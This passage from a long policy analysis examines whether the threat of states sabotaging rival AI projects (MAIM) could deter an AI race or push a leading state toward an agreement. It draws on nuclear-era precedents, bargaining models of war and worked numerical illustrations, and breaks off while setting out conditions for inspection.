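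Under the same reasoning, a government may underestimate the danger. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans build AGI first, expecting to copy it quickly and put it to better use. In that case, China would want to spy on American laboratories, and disabling them would be counterproductive. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which the wide use of AI matters as much as having the best model. Beijing has not yet clearly shown the fear that the first premise describes, though it could come to have it, and perhaps should.

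The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. If they convince leaders that AI will transform the balance of power, those leaders may take the risks seriously, but they may also become more willing to attack. In the models of racing discussed earlier, fear of losing control encourages restraint, but when sabotage is possible, the same fear can be a reason to strike someone else's project.

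### Seeing it in time

Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that governments would struggle to tell how close a rival was to superintelligence. They can most easily count chips, data centres and computing power, but better algorithms can matter just as much and are much harder to observe. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American counterparts. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

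Arnold worries about errors in both directions. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence and recommend sabotage. They might also miss a new model design and fail to act in time. Because missing a real attempt could be fatal, a frightened government would lean towards acting on weak evidence. Its rival would know this, and so might strike first.

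He also points out that states use much the same methods to monitor a rival's project as to steal from it. A spy inside a laboratory might be there either to check that nobody is about to build superintelligence or to copy the methods for building it, and the laboratory's owner would have little reason to tolerate either. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information that makes its projects look less advanced.

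MIRI adds that even a perfectly placed spy might not know what to report. Developers themselves cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and a model's abilities can grow substantially after training, when engineers give it better tools. The proposal is also circular. Its supporters expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs something like an inspection to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI thinks states could avoid this circularity only by threatening assets unrelated to dangerous AI, which would amount to blackmail.

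The most common example of a red line in this debate is the recursion itself. MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could draw the line. A state could approach it in steps too small to provoke a response, and some people think the last stretch could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put that stretch at months to years, which would leave rivals enough time to act.

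They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. Courts enforce laws that contain vague words such as "reasonable", and no hostile state has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly which attack would provoke a nuclear response. They add that if talks fail to make the limits clear, the first and mildest acts of sabotage will do so.

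Vagueness works better in the grid example because a violation, such as half the country losing power, would be obvious even if the limit was imprecise. A recursion would be harder for the attacker to judge because it is invisible and a matter of degree. Even Anthropic and METR disagreed about Anthropic's own threshold.

The United States and China would also differ in how well they could monitor each other's AI development. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China, because American laboratories have weak security and work in an open society, while Chinese companies have close ties to a state with wide powers of surveillance. Openly released Chinese models help American analysts, but they reveal little about secret ones. The threat of sabotage may therefore deter the United States, which is ahead and easier to watch, more than it deters China.

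Sarah Kreps suggests in her chapter of the same volume that the dangerous period is the one before AGI, when states can only guess at each other's progress. She concludes, unusually, that a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow one. Such a race would shorten that period, but it would also leave states less time to correct a wrong guess.

### Stopping it, or only slowing it

A leading AI project is an unusually exposed target. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, are too large and hot to put underground easily. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Most laboratories also have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but the work would take time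 and money that its competitors could spend on research.

Damaging a data centre is much easier than ending a national AI programme. MIRI notes that developers monitor training closely and can restart from an earlier saved version. They also run different kinds of hardware in many places, so an attack that disabled one site might leave the others working. Mazarr and his colleagues doubt that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. In tabletop exercises described in the MIRI analysis, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. The attacks slowed both sides but stopped neither, even when they included physical strikes. The analysis describes these games as a limited sample.

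Hendrycks and Khoja set a lower bar, however. They want MAIM to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. A delay may be enough for a rival, which fears the gap between itself and the leader and can protect itself by closing it. If the United States leads by six months, sabotage that sets it back six months erases the lead, even though the American project survives.

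That works only if the delay is one-sided. In the tabletop exercises both countries attacked, and if both projects lose the same amount of time, the gap between them stays the same. The rival may also find it harder to absorb the damage if it has fewer chips to spare. Sabotage is therefore most useful to a state that can hurt the leader more than the leader can hurt it in return, and the follower may not be able to do that.

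### Whether rivals would dare

Even if China believes the danger is real, sees the bid and can disrupt it, doing so would mean attacking a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of threat as proof that ambiguous deterrence works. If it protects the American power grid, it may also deter China from sabotaging American data centres.

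A government's willingness to attack a rival's AI project depends heavily on how likely it thinks the project is to lead to domination. Suppose the government considers domination by the rival and nuclear war equally bad. Let p be the chance that the project would lead to domination, q the chance that an attack would prevent this, and r the chance that the attack would start a nuclear war. The attack lowers the chance of domination by p × q and raises the chance of nuclear war by r, so the government attacks if p × q is greater than r. If q is one half, a government that puts p at 90 percent would accept up to a 45 percent risk of nuclear war, while one that puts p at 10 percent would accept no more than 5 percent (author's own calculation). Critics who doubt that the threat is credible may be assuming a low p, and its defenders a high one.

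Current norms are another obstacle, because states regard a large training run as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. RAND's commentators called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that a state pursuing total dominance is the aggressor and a state that disrupts it is defending itself. They expect norms to change to reflect this view, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but norms would have to change before a crisis to make the threat credible during one.

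The likelihood of an attack also depends on which state is considering it. Most of this debate is about China attacking an American project, but a state with no hope of catching up has less to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia, which might prefer outright preventive war if it could neither disrupt the leading projects nor steal their results. An agreement between the United States and China would not remove Russia's motive to attack.

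The leader could attack too. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of variables that make preventive war more or less likely. A version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* applies the framework to three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one. This is a problem for MAIM, which depends on the weaker side acting early. A state that already has AGI may believe it can win with few losses, whereas a state that fears a rival's future AGI would have to attack based on a forecast.

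### Whether the developer holds back

Even a credible threat might not stop the leader. The RAND commentary argued that a state which halts its own programme loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it, so it may as well try. The point becomes clearer with numbers. Let V be what the developer gains if the project succeeds, k what it loses if sabotage defeats the project, both compared with holding back, and s the chance that sabotage works. The developer holds back only if

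s ≥ V / (V + k)

If the prize is ten times the loss, sabotage has to work at least 91 percent of the time to deter a rival, and if it is a hundred times the loss, 99 percent. But if the threat includes wider hostilities that would make the loss as large as the prize, 50 percent is enough (author's own calculation). This is why MIRI expects MAIM to shift from denial towards punishment. Sabotage that only delays a project can't outweigh the hope of permanent dominance, so deterring a determined rival would require threatening far more than its data centres. Deterrence theorists often consider threats of punishment less stable than denial.

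The threat of sabotage may even make the leader speed up. If it reaches superintelligence before it is attacked, it may be able to prevent any attack, so Mazarr thinks a fast enough racer can effectively cancel its rival's deterrent. Wildeford and Delaney describe another way to resist, in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortifies its data centres and makes its progress hard for rivals to assess. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than accepting MAIM without clear red lines. Domestic politics might also encourage resistance, because a president who slowed down under a Chinese threat would look weak.

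In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. It would also have reason to avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, such as a full recursion. If it pressed on despite warnings and mild sabotage, other governments would have clear evidence of its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". The first two points seem right. The third is less reassuring, because it describes what happens after deterrence has failed, when the remaining options for escalation are the most dangerous.

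Delaney is more optimistic about the American response. He argues that most voters would rather avoid nuclear war than dominate the world, and that a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI. Washington could then slow down without admitting it had given in, for example by citing its own safety concerns.

He puts the chance that China will come to expect near-total disempowerment at about 70 percent. If it does, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it takes action that delays American development by at least six months. If both happen, he puts the chance that the United States backs down at 60 percent. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent. These figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show how a sympathetic reader can find every step more likely than not and still expect the whole sequence to fail.

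### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have faced a similar choice whenever a rival seemed close to a nuclear weapon. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers such cases from 1941 to 2000. States considered attacks more often than they carried them out, and many of the attacks took place during existing wars. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking a country if they had fought it before, if its foreign policy differed sharply from their own, or if it was highly autocratic.

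The table sets out four cases that bear on the premises of MAIM.

| Target | What the attacker did | How far it set the target back | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered an attack and decided against it | Not at all | China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor | It closed one route to a bomb and left a slower one | Iraq began a secret weapons programme |
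| Iran, around 2010 | The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges | Estimates run from very little to about two years | Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | Early American estimates ran from a few months to two years | Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors |

The Chinese case most resembles the American and Chinese position today, because it involved a superpower and a large rival that it expected to grow stronger. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, reconstructs the deliberations. In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let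 China test a bomb than attack alone and unprovoked. A State Department study had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance enough to justify the risks of an attack.

American intelligence agencies also misjudged the timing of China's first nuclear test and the material the bomb would use. In late August 1964, they judged that the test would probably come after the end of the year, but it took place seven weeks after that estimate. The bomb used enriched uranium, not the plutonium analysts had expected. They made these errors even though they had photographs of the test site and were looking for physical facilities, which are much harder to hide than an algorithm.

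Israel did attack in 1981, and the raid succeeded completely as a military operation. But in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that it triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, although it also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical path. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War missed much of the programme, but inspectors with access on the ground uncovered and dismantled it.

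Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is the nearest precedent for covert sabotage of a computer-run project. According to MIRI, it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran had no trouble continuing its nuclear program, but it didn't retaliate with force, which supports the idea that states can use the lower rungs of the escalation ladder without starting a war.

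The strikes of June 2025 hit Fordow, an enrichment plant that Iran had built inside a mountain to protect it from attack. They damaged the programme, but afterwards inspectors could no longer verify where Iran kept about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. If Iran is the model for MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, then a state that chooses sabotage should expect to have to repeat it.

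Not every target rebuilds. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have tried again, though civil war broke out there four years later. A delay can also be valuable if, for example, the government changes or a war intervenes. On the whole, the record supports the claim that some states will attack when they feel threatened enough, but gives much less support to the claim that attacks end programmes. It gives almost no support to the claim that the threat alone makes a determined government stop, since Iraq and Iran both continued their programmes knowing that Israel might strike.

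These cases are a limited guide to AI sabotage because none of the four targets had nuclear weapons at the time, whereas the United States and China both do. In 1969, when China had a small arsenal, Soviet leaders considered striking its nuclear facilities but held back. AI sabotage between the main powers would be far more dangerous than anything in the table, which makes the threat harder to believe.

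The other difference favours MAIM. A bomb built two years late is roughly as useful as it would have been earlier, but a lead in AI loses its value if the rival catches up during the delay. Delays that looked disappointing in Iraq and Iran could therefore matter more in a race where the benefit depends on being clearly ahead.

### Exposed or protected

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a MIRI research agenda, examines a world in which states keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher think this world is stable only if rivals can see each other's projects clearly and disrupt them easily. Security would have to be good enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for foreign governments to get in. That level of security would be hard to engineer, and it would shift as AI changes both attack and defence.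 Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this world as high, though they consider loss of control less likely than in an open race.

Others at RAND want to protect the projects instead. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each disperses and hardens its own so that an attack would achieve little. The proposal rests on the view that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one side a decisive advantage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient American AI industry, along with the ability to counter new AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avert disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or restrict it.

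Hendrycks and Khoja consider a secretive and heavily fortified race the most dangerous outcome, because a rival that can neither see a project nor stop it will assume the worst. Much of the disagreement over fortification is about the speed of AI progress. If progress is gradual, fortified projects reduce tension, since nobody has to fear a sudden attack or can gain a decisive lead overnight. If AI systems developing better AI could produce superintelligence within months, fortification would hide the progress that rivals most need to see. A government that saw a rival building such defenses would have a reason to attack before they were finished.

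## Why a leader who expects sabotage may refuse to sign

A leader that expects sabotage may refuse to sign an agreement if it suspects that the attack could come anyway. It would then have given up speed and secrecy and still be in danger, so it might prefer to fortify its projects and try to finish before anyone can stop it. Without that suspicion, the threat of sabotage should make an agreement more attractive, because a state that stops racing removes its rival's main reason to attack.

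### The argument

The case for refusing has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If the leader races, its rival will probably try to sabotage its projects.
2. If the leader signs, some risk of sabotage remains.
3. Signing slows the leader down and makes its projects easier to attack.
4. The leader therefore does better by refusing, hardening its sites and hurrying.

Taken alone, the first premise is a reason to sign, so the argument depends mostly on the second. The leader only has to believe that signing would not make it much safer. It doesn't have to want world domination or think its rival unusually hostile.

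### A threat needs a promise

Thomas Schelling saw this difficulty in every kind of threat. His chapter "The Art of Commitment", in *Arms and Influence*, gives the example of a man who says, "One more step and I shoot." The threat works only if the other person also believes that the man won't shoot if they stop. Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Schelling adds that an enemy who thinks we are about to attack anyway has more reason to do what we wanted to prevent, and to do it sooner. A leader that expects its data centres to be sabotaged whatever it signs has the same reason to hurry.

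The promise that goes with a threat is called an assurance. Schelling thought assurances were easier to give with deterrence than with compellence, a word he coined. Deterrence is meant to keep an adversary from starting something, and each day the adversary holds back and goes unpunished confirms that the threat is conditional. Compellence is meant to make an adversary do something, such as retreat. A demand to "go back" doesn't specify how far, so an adversary who retreats a mile has to trust that nobody will then demand a second.

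Supporters of MAIM describe it as deterrence, which fits a warning against starting a fully automated research programme. But a leader already developing AI at full speed may face demands to slow down, open its data centres and abandon work in progress. Those demands are compellence, because they require the leader to change what it is already doing, and it would be hard for the leader to know when it had done enough.

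Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that whatever a state does to make its threat more believable tends to make its promise of restraint less believable. He calls this the assurance dilemma. For example, China might need to break into the networks of American AI projects in advance to threaten them convincingly, and it would still have that access after the United States signed an agreement.

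Coercion fails more often than its users expect. Pauly cites three counts of American threats, which put their success rate at 18, 29 and 31 percent. He gives three reasons why a target may fear punishment even after it complies, and all three could apply to an AI agreement:

- **The coercer has several demands.** China and the United States also quarrel over Taiwan, trade and chips, so Washington might wonder whether a concession on AI would end the pressure. Pauly's remedy is to attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that a partial concession avoids some of the pain.
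- **There are several coercers.** A Chinese promise would not bind Russia. The coercer has to show that it can restrain others who might attack.
- **Complying reveals information.** An honest account of American progress might frighten Beijing more than its own guesses had. A coercer can reduce this fear by telling the target what it already knows.

Pauly thinks an assurance can work without being perfect, because targets will accept some risk of being punished even if they comply when defiance looks worse. How much risk a leader should accept depends on what it expects from racing. Rivals, however, find assurances hard to give.

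### The commitment problem

A government can make a promise sincerely and have no reason to keep it a few years later. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why rational states ever fight, given that war is costly and there is always some settlement both sides would prefer. One of his answers is the commitment problem, which is that nobody can hold the states to the settlement. The problem is worst when one state's power is growing.

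In Fearon's model, state A is rising and state B is in relative decline. In each period they divide something worth 1. A makes a demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. A's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and rises to p₂ for good in the second. Both states value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, and war costs B a single amount, c. B attacks in the first period if

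δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose that A's chance of winning rises from 40 to 60 percent, δ is 0.9 and c is 2. The left side is 0.14 and the right side is 0.02, so B attacks. Fighting at once is worth 4 to B. If B waits, A can give it at most this period's entire prize, worth 1. From the next period on, A is strong enough to leave B only 0.2 per period, which adds 1.8 after discounting, so waiting is worth at most 2.8 (author's own calculation). A would promise B a larger share of the future to avoid the war, but once A had grown stronger, it would have no reason to keep that promise.

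In this story, A is the United States and B is China. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's analysis to superintelligence and finds the commitment problem a more important cause of war than secrecy about strength and resolve. Better diplomacy wouldn't remove the commitment problem, because the states in the model understand each other perfectly and neither is greedy. Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects A to invade.

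Some people in China already describe a fear of living on terms set by whoever wins the AI race. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Liu, who speaks for himself and not for Beijing, imagines a future in which a few companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority. He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced systems.

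Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several apparently different causes of war. He measures the cost of fighting as d, the share of the prize that fighting destroys. If both states are patient enough, the declining one attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the rise in the other state's chance of winning. A rise of 20 percentage points makes an attack worthwhile if fighting would destroy less than about 17 percent of the prize. If fighting would destroy more than half of the prize, an attack is never worthwhile, even if the other state would otherwise go from certain defeat to certain victory (author's own calculation).

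By this measure it would be very hard to justify a nuclear war to stop an AI project, but cheap, covert sabotage might be worthwhile over a modest shift in power. In Powell's model the attacker settles the matter permanently, but a saboteur may gain only a delay and then face the same choice again.

### Why the leader cannot trust the rival either

An agreement that let China catch up would make China the rising state, and Washington would have to consider what Beijing might demand or do once the American lead was gone. Fearon describes a similar worry in Finland in 1939, when Stalin wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that he considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they did not trust him to stop there, and the Soviet Union went to war with them. Such territory is dangerous to concede because it strengthens the state that receives it. Giving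 up a lead in AI, or revealing in detail where one's chips are, is dangerous for the same reason.

Powell adds that the size of each concession matters. If each one shifts power only slightly, the two sides can keep adjusting without a fight. But a concession that changes the balance abruptly, such as giving up control of a mountain pass, can lead to one. This suggests that a leader in AI would find it easier to slow down in steps than to give up its whole lead at once.

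The rival might also gain just from striking first. In Powell's model, if attacking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and fighting destroys less than about 9 percent of the prize, at least one side gains by attacking, however the prize is divided (author's own calculation). A rival that crippled a compliant leader's data centres could take the lead, and it might lose very little if the sabotage was covert.

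Fearon makes a more cautious claim about this danger. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. European leaders in 1914 believed that striking first brought huge advantages, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. An AI agreement could probably survive some temptation of this kind if the governments were otherwise on good terms, but it might not if they signed it during a crisis over Taiwan.

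### A worked illustration

The following numbers are invented, but they show how the premises fit together. Suppose the leader values the possible outcomes like this:

| Outcome | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| It races and nobody stops it | 100 |
| It signs and both sides keep the agreement | 70 |
| It races and the rival sabotages it | 20 |
| It signs and the rival sabotages it anyway | 10 |

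Sabotage after signing is the worst outcome because the leader has also lost time. Let s be the chance that sabotage stops the leader if it races, and r the chance that sabotage stops it after it signs. Racing is worth 100 − 80s, and signing is worth 70 − 60r. The leader signs only if

r ≤ (80s − 30) / 60

If sabotage of a racer succeeds half the time, racing is worth 60 to the leader, who signs only if the risk after signing is at most 1 in 6. If sabotage succeeds only 20 percent of the time, racing is worth 84, and the leader refuses to sign even if signing carries no risk.

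| Chance that sabotage stops a racer | Value of racing | Highest risk after signing that the leader accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 84 | It refuses even at zero risk |
| 37.5 percent | 70 | Zero |
| 50 percent | 60 | 17 percent |
| 75 percent | 40 | 50 percent |
| 90 percent | 28 | 70 percent |

The threat of sabotage therefore has to be strong for a leader who races and much weaker for one who signs. Near the middle of the table, where sabotage is about as likely to fail as to succeed, the threat to a signatory has to be nearly absent. If the risk is the same either way, the leader refuses to sign however high it is, because racing is then always worth at least 10 more than signing. This illustrates Schelling's point that a threat can't improve the leader's conduct unless it depends on that conduct.

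Making the agreement more valuable or betrayal less damaging can also persuade a leader to sign, without a stronger threat of sabotage. If a kept agreement were worth 90 instead of 70, a leader facing a 20 percent chance of sabotage would sign as long as the risk of betrayal after signing was no more than 7.5 percent. With the agreement back at 70 and a 50 percent threat of sabotage against racers, a leader left with 50 after betrayal instead of 10 would accept a betrayal risk of up to 50 percent.

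### Where the premises are weakest

China might never dare to sabotage a state with thousands of nuclear weapons, or might prefer to steal American models. Either would undermine the first premise without making the leader sign. A leader that feels safe while racing is in the top row of the table, where it refuses to sign for a simpler reason.

The second premise is more vulnerable. China's motive for attacking is that American power is growing, and an agreement that stops the growth removes the motive. In Powell's inequality, if Δ is zero, the declining state never attacks as long as fighting has any cost. China would also lose by attacking, because it would restart a race in which it was behind and might start a war. The United States wouldn't need to trust China to keep the agreement, since keeping it would be in China's own interest.

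This is probably the best reply to the whole argument, but it would require a lot from the agreement. The limits would have to cover whatever was shifting the balance of power. If they stopped large training runs while American companies kept adding chips and improving their methods, Beijing might still expect to be much weaker in a few years. Beijing would also have to believe that the Americans had stopped. Even then, a rival that saw an advantage in striking first would still have some reason to attack a leader that was no longer growing stronger.

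As for the third premise, signing slows the rival too, and the leader may have little secrecy left to lose. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival would learn little new from monitoring data centres for superintelligence from outside, because they would be hard to hide anyway. Inspections inside the buildings are riskier, because evidence good enough to prove compliance may also help an attacker. A leader will also want inspection to work before it gives anything up, while a rival will want the leader to stop first. A similar dispute over sequence helped defeat the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy.

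Even if all three premises are true, refusal may not be safer, because hardening takes time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) estimates that an underground data centre would take several times as long to build as an ordinary one, and a rival could attack before it was finished. Suppose the finished defences would cut the chance of successful sabotage to 20 percent. With the values above, the leader would still prefer a perfectly safe agreement unless the chance of losing the project during construction was below about 22 percent (author's own calculation).

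Fearon's model helps explain why a rival might not wait until the defences are finished. B attacks early partly because it can't commit to fighting later, when A makes its larger demands. B would have less need to attack now if it could reliably threaten A later, but hardened sites remove that threat. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security may deter talented researchers and tends to concentrate a project in one place, where a single attack could destroy it. A leader in a hurry is also more likely to lose control of what it builds.

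### Vulnerability as a reason to negotiate

Supporters of MAIM draw the opposite conclusion from the same danger. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". In their view, states won't accept intrusive verification without a strong reason, and the prospect of sabotage provides one. They also think wary governments would reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them. Sabotage would then help enforce the agreement as well as motivate states to sign it. Hendrycks and colleagues even propose that states formally agree not to fortify their projects.

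The illustration supports part of this. Suppose the rival is certain to attack a leader that races, and each attack succeeds half the time. The leader then signs if it puts the chance that the rival would attack a signatory at one in three or less. If attacks succeed 90 percent of the time, that threshold rises to 78 percent (author's own calculation). A highly vulnerable leader can accept a less reliable rival because racing is such a poor alternative.

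Fearon's analysis gives a vulnerable leader another reason to negotiate. A rising state may gain by limiting its own growth, because the limits can prevent an attack on it. He compares this to the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that acquired territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains. By this reasoning, a treaty would protect the leader from rivals who might attack because they fear its success.

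This argument is weaker if vulnerability also raises the leader's risk after signing. The rival could use the same access to American networks to punish a breach or to cripple a leader that had complied. If inspections made attacks on a signatory more effective, the leader would need more confidence that the rival would not attack. In the case where half of all attacks on a racer succeed, suppose that 80 percent of attacks on an inspected signatory would succeed. The leader could then accept only about a one-in-five chance of being attacked after signing, instead of one in three (author's own calculation).

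A leader immune to sabotage would have less reason to bargain, as supporters of vulnerability argue. But a rival that wants the leader to sign an agreement, and not just to delay its project, has to put at least as much effort into its promise not to attack a leader that complies as into its threat. Most of the measures proposed for MAIM concern the threat: detecting a dangerous project, disabling it and warning its owner. Inspection could support both the threat and the promise, since a government that knows its rival has complied has less reason to attack.

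### Expecting to win

A leader may refuse to sign for reasons unrelated to sabotage. The simplest is that it expects to win. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests little willingness to accept a limit that would stop the leader before it won. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, the commentator Leavy (2026) endorsed that view and attacked proposals to slow down. Wildeford and Delaney, who are more worried about the race, also see a drawback to accepting MAIM, which is that the United States would give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic.

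In the illustration, this leader puts a low number on s, a high number on an unhindered race, or both. Better assurances wouldn't change its mind. It would sign only if it came to think it might lose or that winning was dangerous.

### Keeping the lead and bargaining later

A more patient leader might prefer to sign an agreement later. It could reason that a stronger state gets better terms, and that a longer lead would leave more time for safety work when the danger becomes acute. Signing now would trade away an advantage that might be much more useful in two years.

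Anthropic made the best-known recent case for extending the American lead in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, published in May 2026. In the first scenario, democracies have a commanding lead by 2028, which Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI* gives as 12 to 24 months. They achieve it by tightening controls on advanced chips, stopping Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones, and adopting AI faster themselves. In the second, China's developers are competitive near the frontier. Anthropic warns that the chance to lock in the lead may not last long.

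Anthropic was not arguing against restraint in general. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) described the company as urging its rivals to pursue a form of AI arms control. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, he also argued that working with China would allow more time for safety. The positions are compatible if a lead lets its holder slow down without falling behind. But a government could also take the May paper as a reason to delay any agreement until its lead was larger.

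Waiting is risky even if the later terms are better. Suppose, in the illustration, that a later agreement would be worth 85 to the leader instead of 70. Waiting is then better than a perfectly safe agreement today only if the chance of successful sabotage in the meantime is below about 23 percent (author's own calculation). The leader might also lose its lead to theft or to a Chinese breakthrough, which would lower that threshold.

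The plan has a deeper difficulty, the commitment problem. It would make the leader much stronger before negotiating, which gives a rival reason to act early. American officials could promise to be generous later, but Beijing would have to trust them. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei had earlier written of democracies using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to doubt that waiting would bring a better offer. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

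Chinese reactions to the May paper suggest that the strategy is already doing diplomatic harm. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that the company had recommended pressure instead of dialogue. The newspaper's public position doesn't show what Chinese officials would accept in private. Outside China, ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* also criticized the company, accusing it of stating its beliefs about the contest with more confidence than the facts supported.

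Bargaining later makes most sense if the lead is secure, grows slowly and doesn't frighten the rival into acting. Those conditions are hard to meet together. A lead large enough to get the leader much better terms is also large enough to alarm Beijing, and a leader that far ahead may no longer see a reason to bargain.

### Doubting the danger

The value of 100 for an unhindered race assumes that the leader can control what it builds. Suppose that an unhindered race has some chance of ending in a catastrophe worth 0. With a 20 percent chance of sabotage, the leader would prefer a perfectly safe agreement if it put the chance of catastrophe above 17.5 percent. If it counted catastrophe as a loss of 100, the threshold would fall to just under 9 percent (author's own calculation). A government that puts the risk at 1 percent would refuse to sign in either case.

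A leader could also knowingly accept the danger because it fears losing the race more. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

### Domestic politics

A president might refuse to sign an agreement because it would be unpopular, even if it would make the country safer. Yielding to a Chinese threat would look weak, so the more openly China made the threat, the harder it would be for an American president to accept the deal it was meant to produce. A president could yield more easily to quiet pressure, but would also be more likely to miss it. Domestic pressure can also favor signing, and Wildeford and Delaney note that anti-war feeling might push the United States into a settlement it should have rejected.

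How leaders describe the rival also matters. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser's letter to The Straits Times, makes this point about Amodei's September essay. It cites research in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. A politician who wins support for AI spending by calling China a mortal danger may find it hard to defend a treaty with China afterwards.

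### Telling the reasons apart

The right response to a refusal depends on the reason for it. A leader that fears sabotage after signing might change its mind if the rival promised not to attack and gave some evidence that the promise was sincere. The same promise would make little difference to a leader that expected to win, and it might even encourage one that was waiting for better terms to keep waiting, since doing so would be safer.

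A leader's behaviour in negotiations would offer some clues about whether it feared sabotage. If it did, it would probably ask for protection of its data centres, limits on what inspectors could see, and a right to resume work after an attack. A leader confident of victory would have little interest in discussing any of this. Hardening of data centres is weaker evidence, because a company worried about thieves or terrorists would also want better security.

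The public record of 2026 mostly suggests that Washington refused limits on AI development for reasons other than fear of sabotage. Trump spoke of preserving American leadership and rejected strong regulation, and the talks with China dealt with incidents, testing and military decisions. A government is unlikely to admit it fears that a rival could disable its most important projects, so Washington's silence doesn't rule that fear out. Still, its stated reasons could be enough to explain the refusal. The fear will probably matter more if American leaders come to want an agreement and start asking what would happen to them after they signed.

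## Inspection: how fast cheating is caught and what it exposes

A leader that agreed to stop would want to check that its rival had stopped too. It would also have to let the rival's inspectors in, and would worry about what else they saw. Inspection therefore has to catch cheating soon enough for the other side to act, without making the inspected state much easier to attack.

### Detection, response and breakout

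The first condition is about time. If D is the detection lag, R the time the other side needs to respond effectively, and B the cheater's breakout time, inspection protects the other side only if

D + R < B

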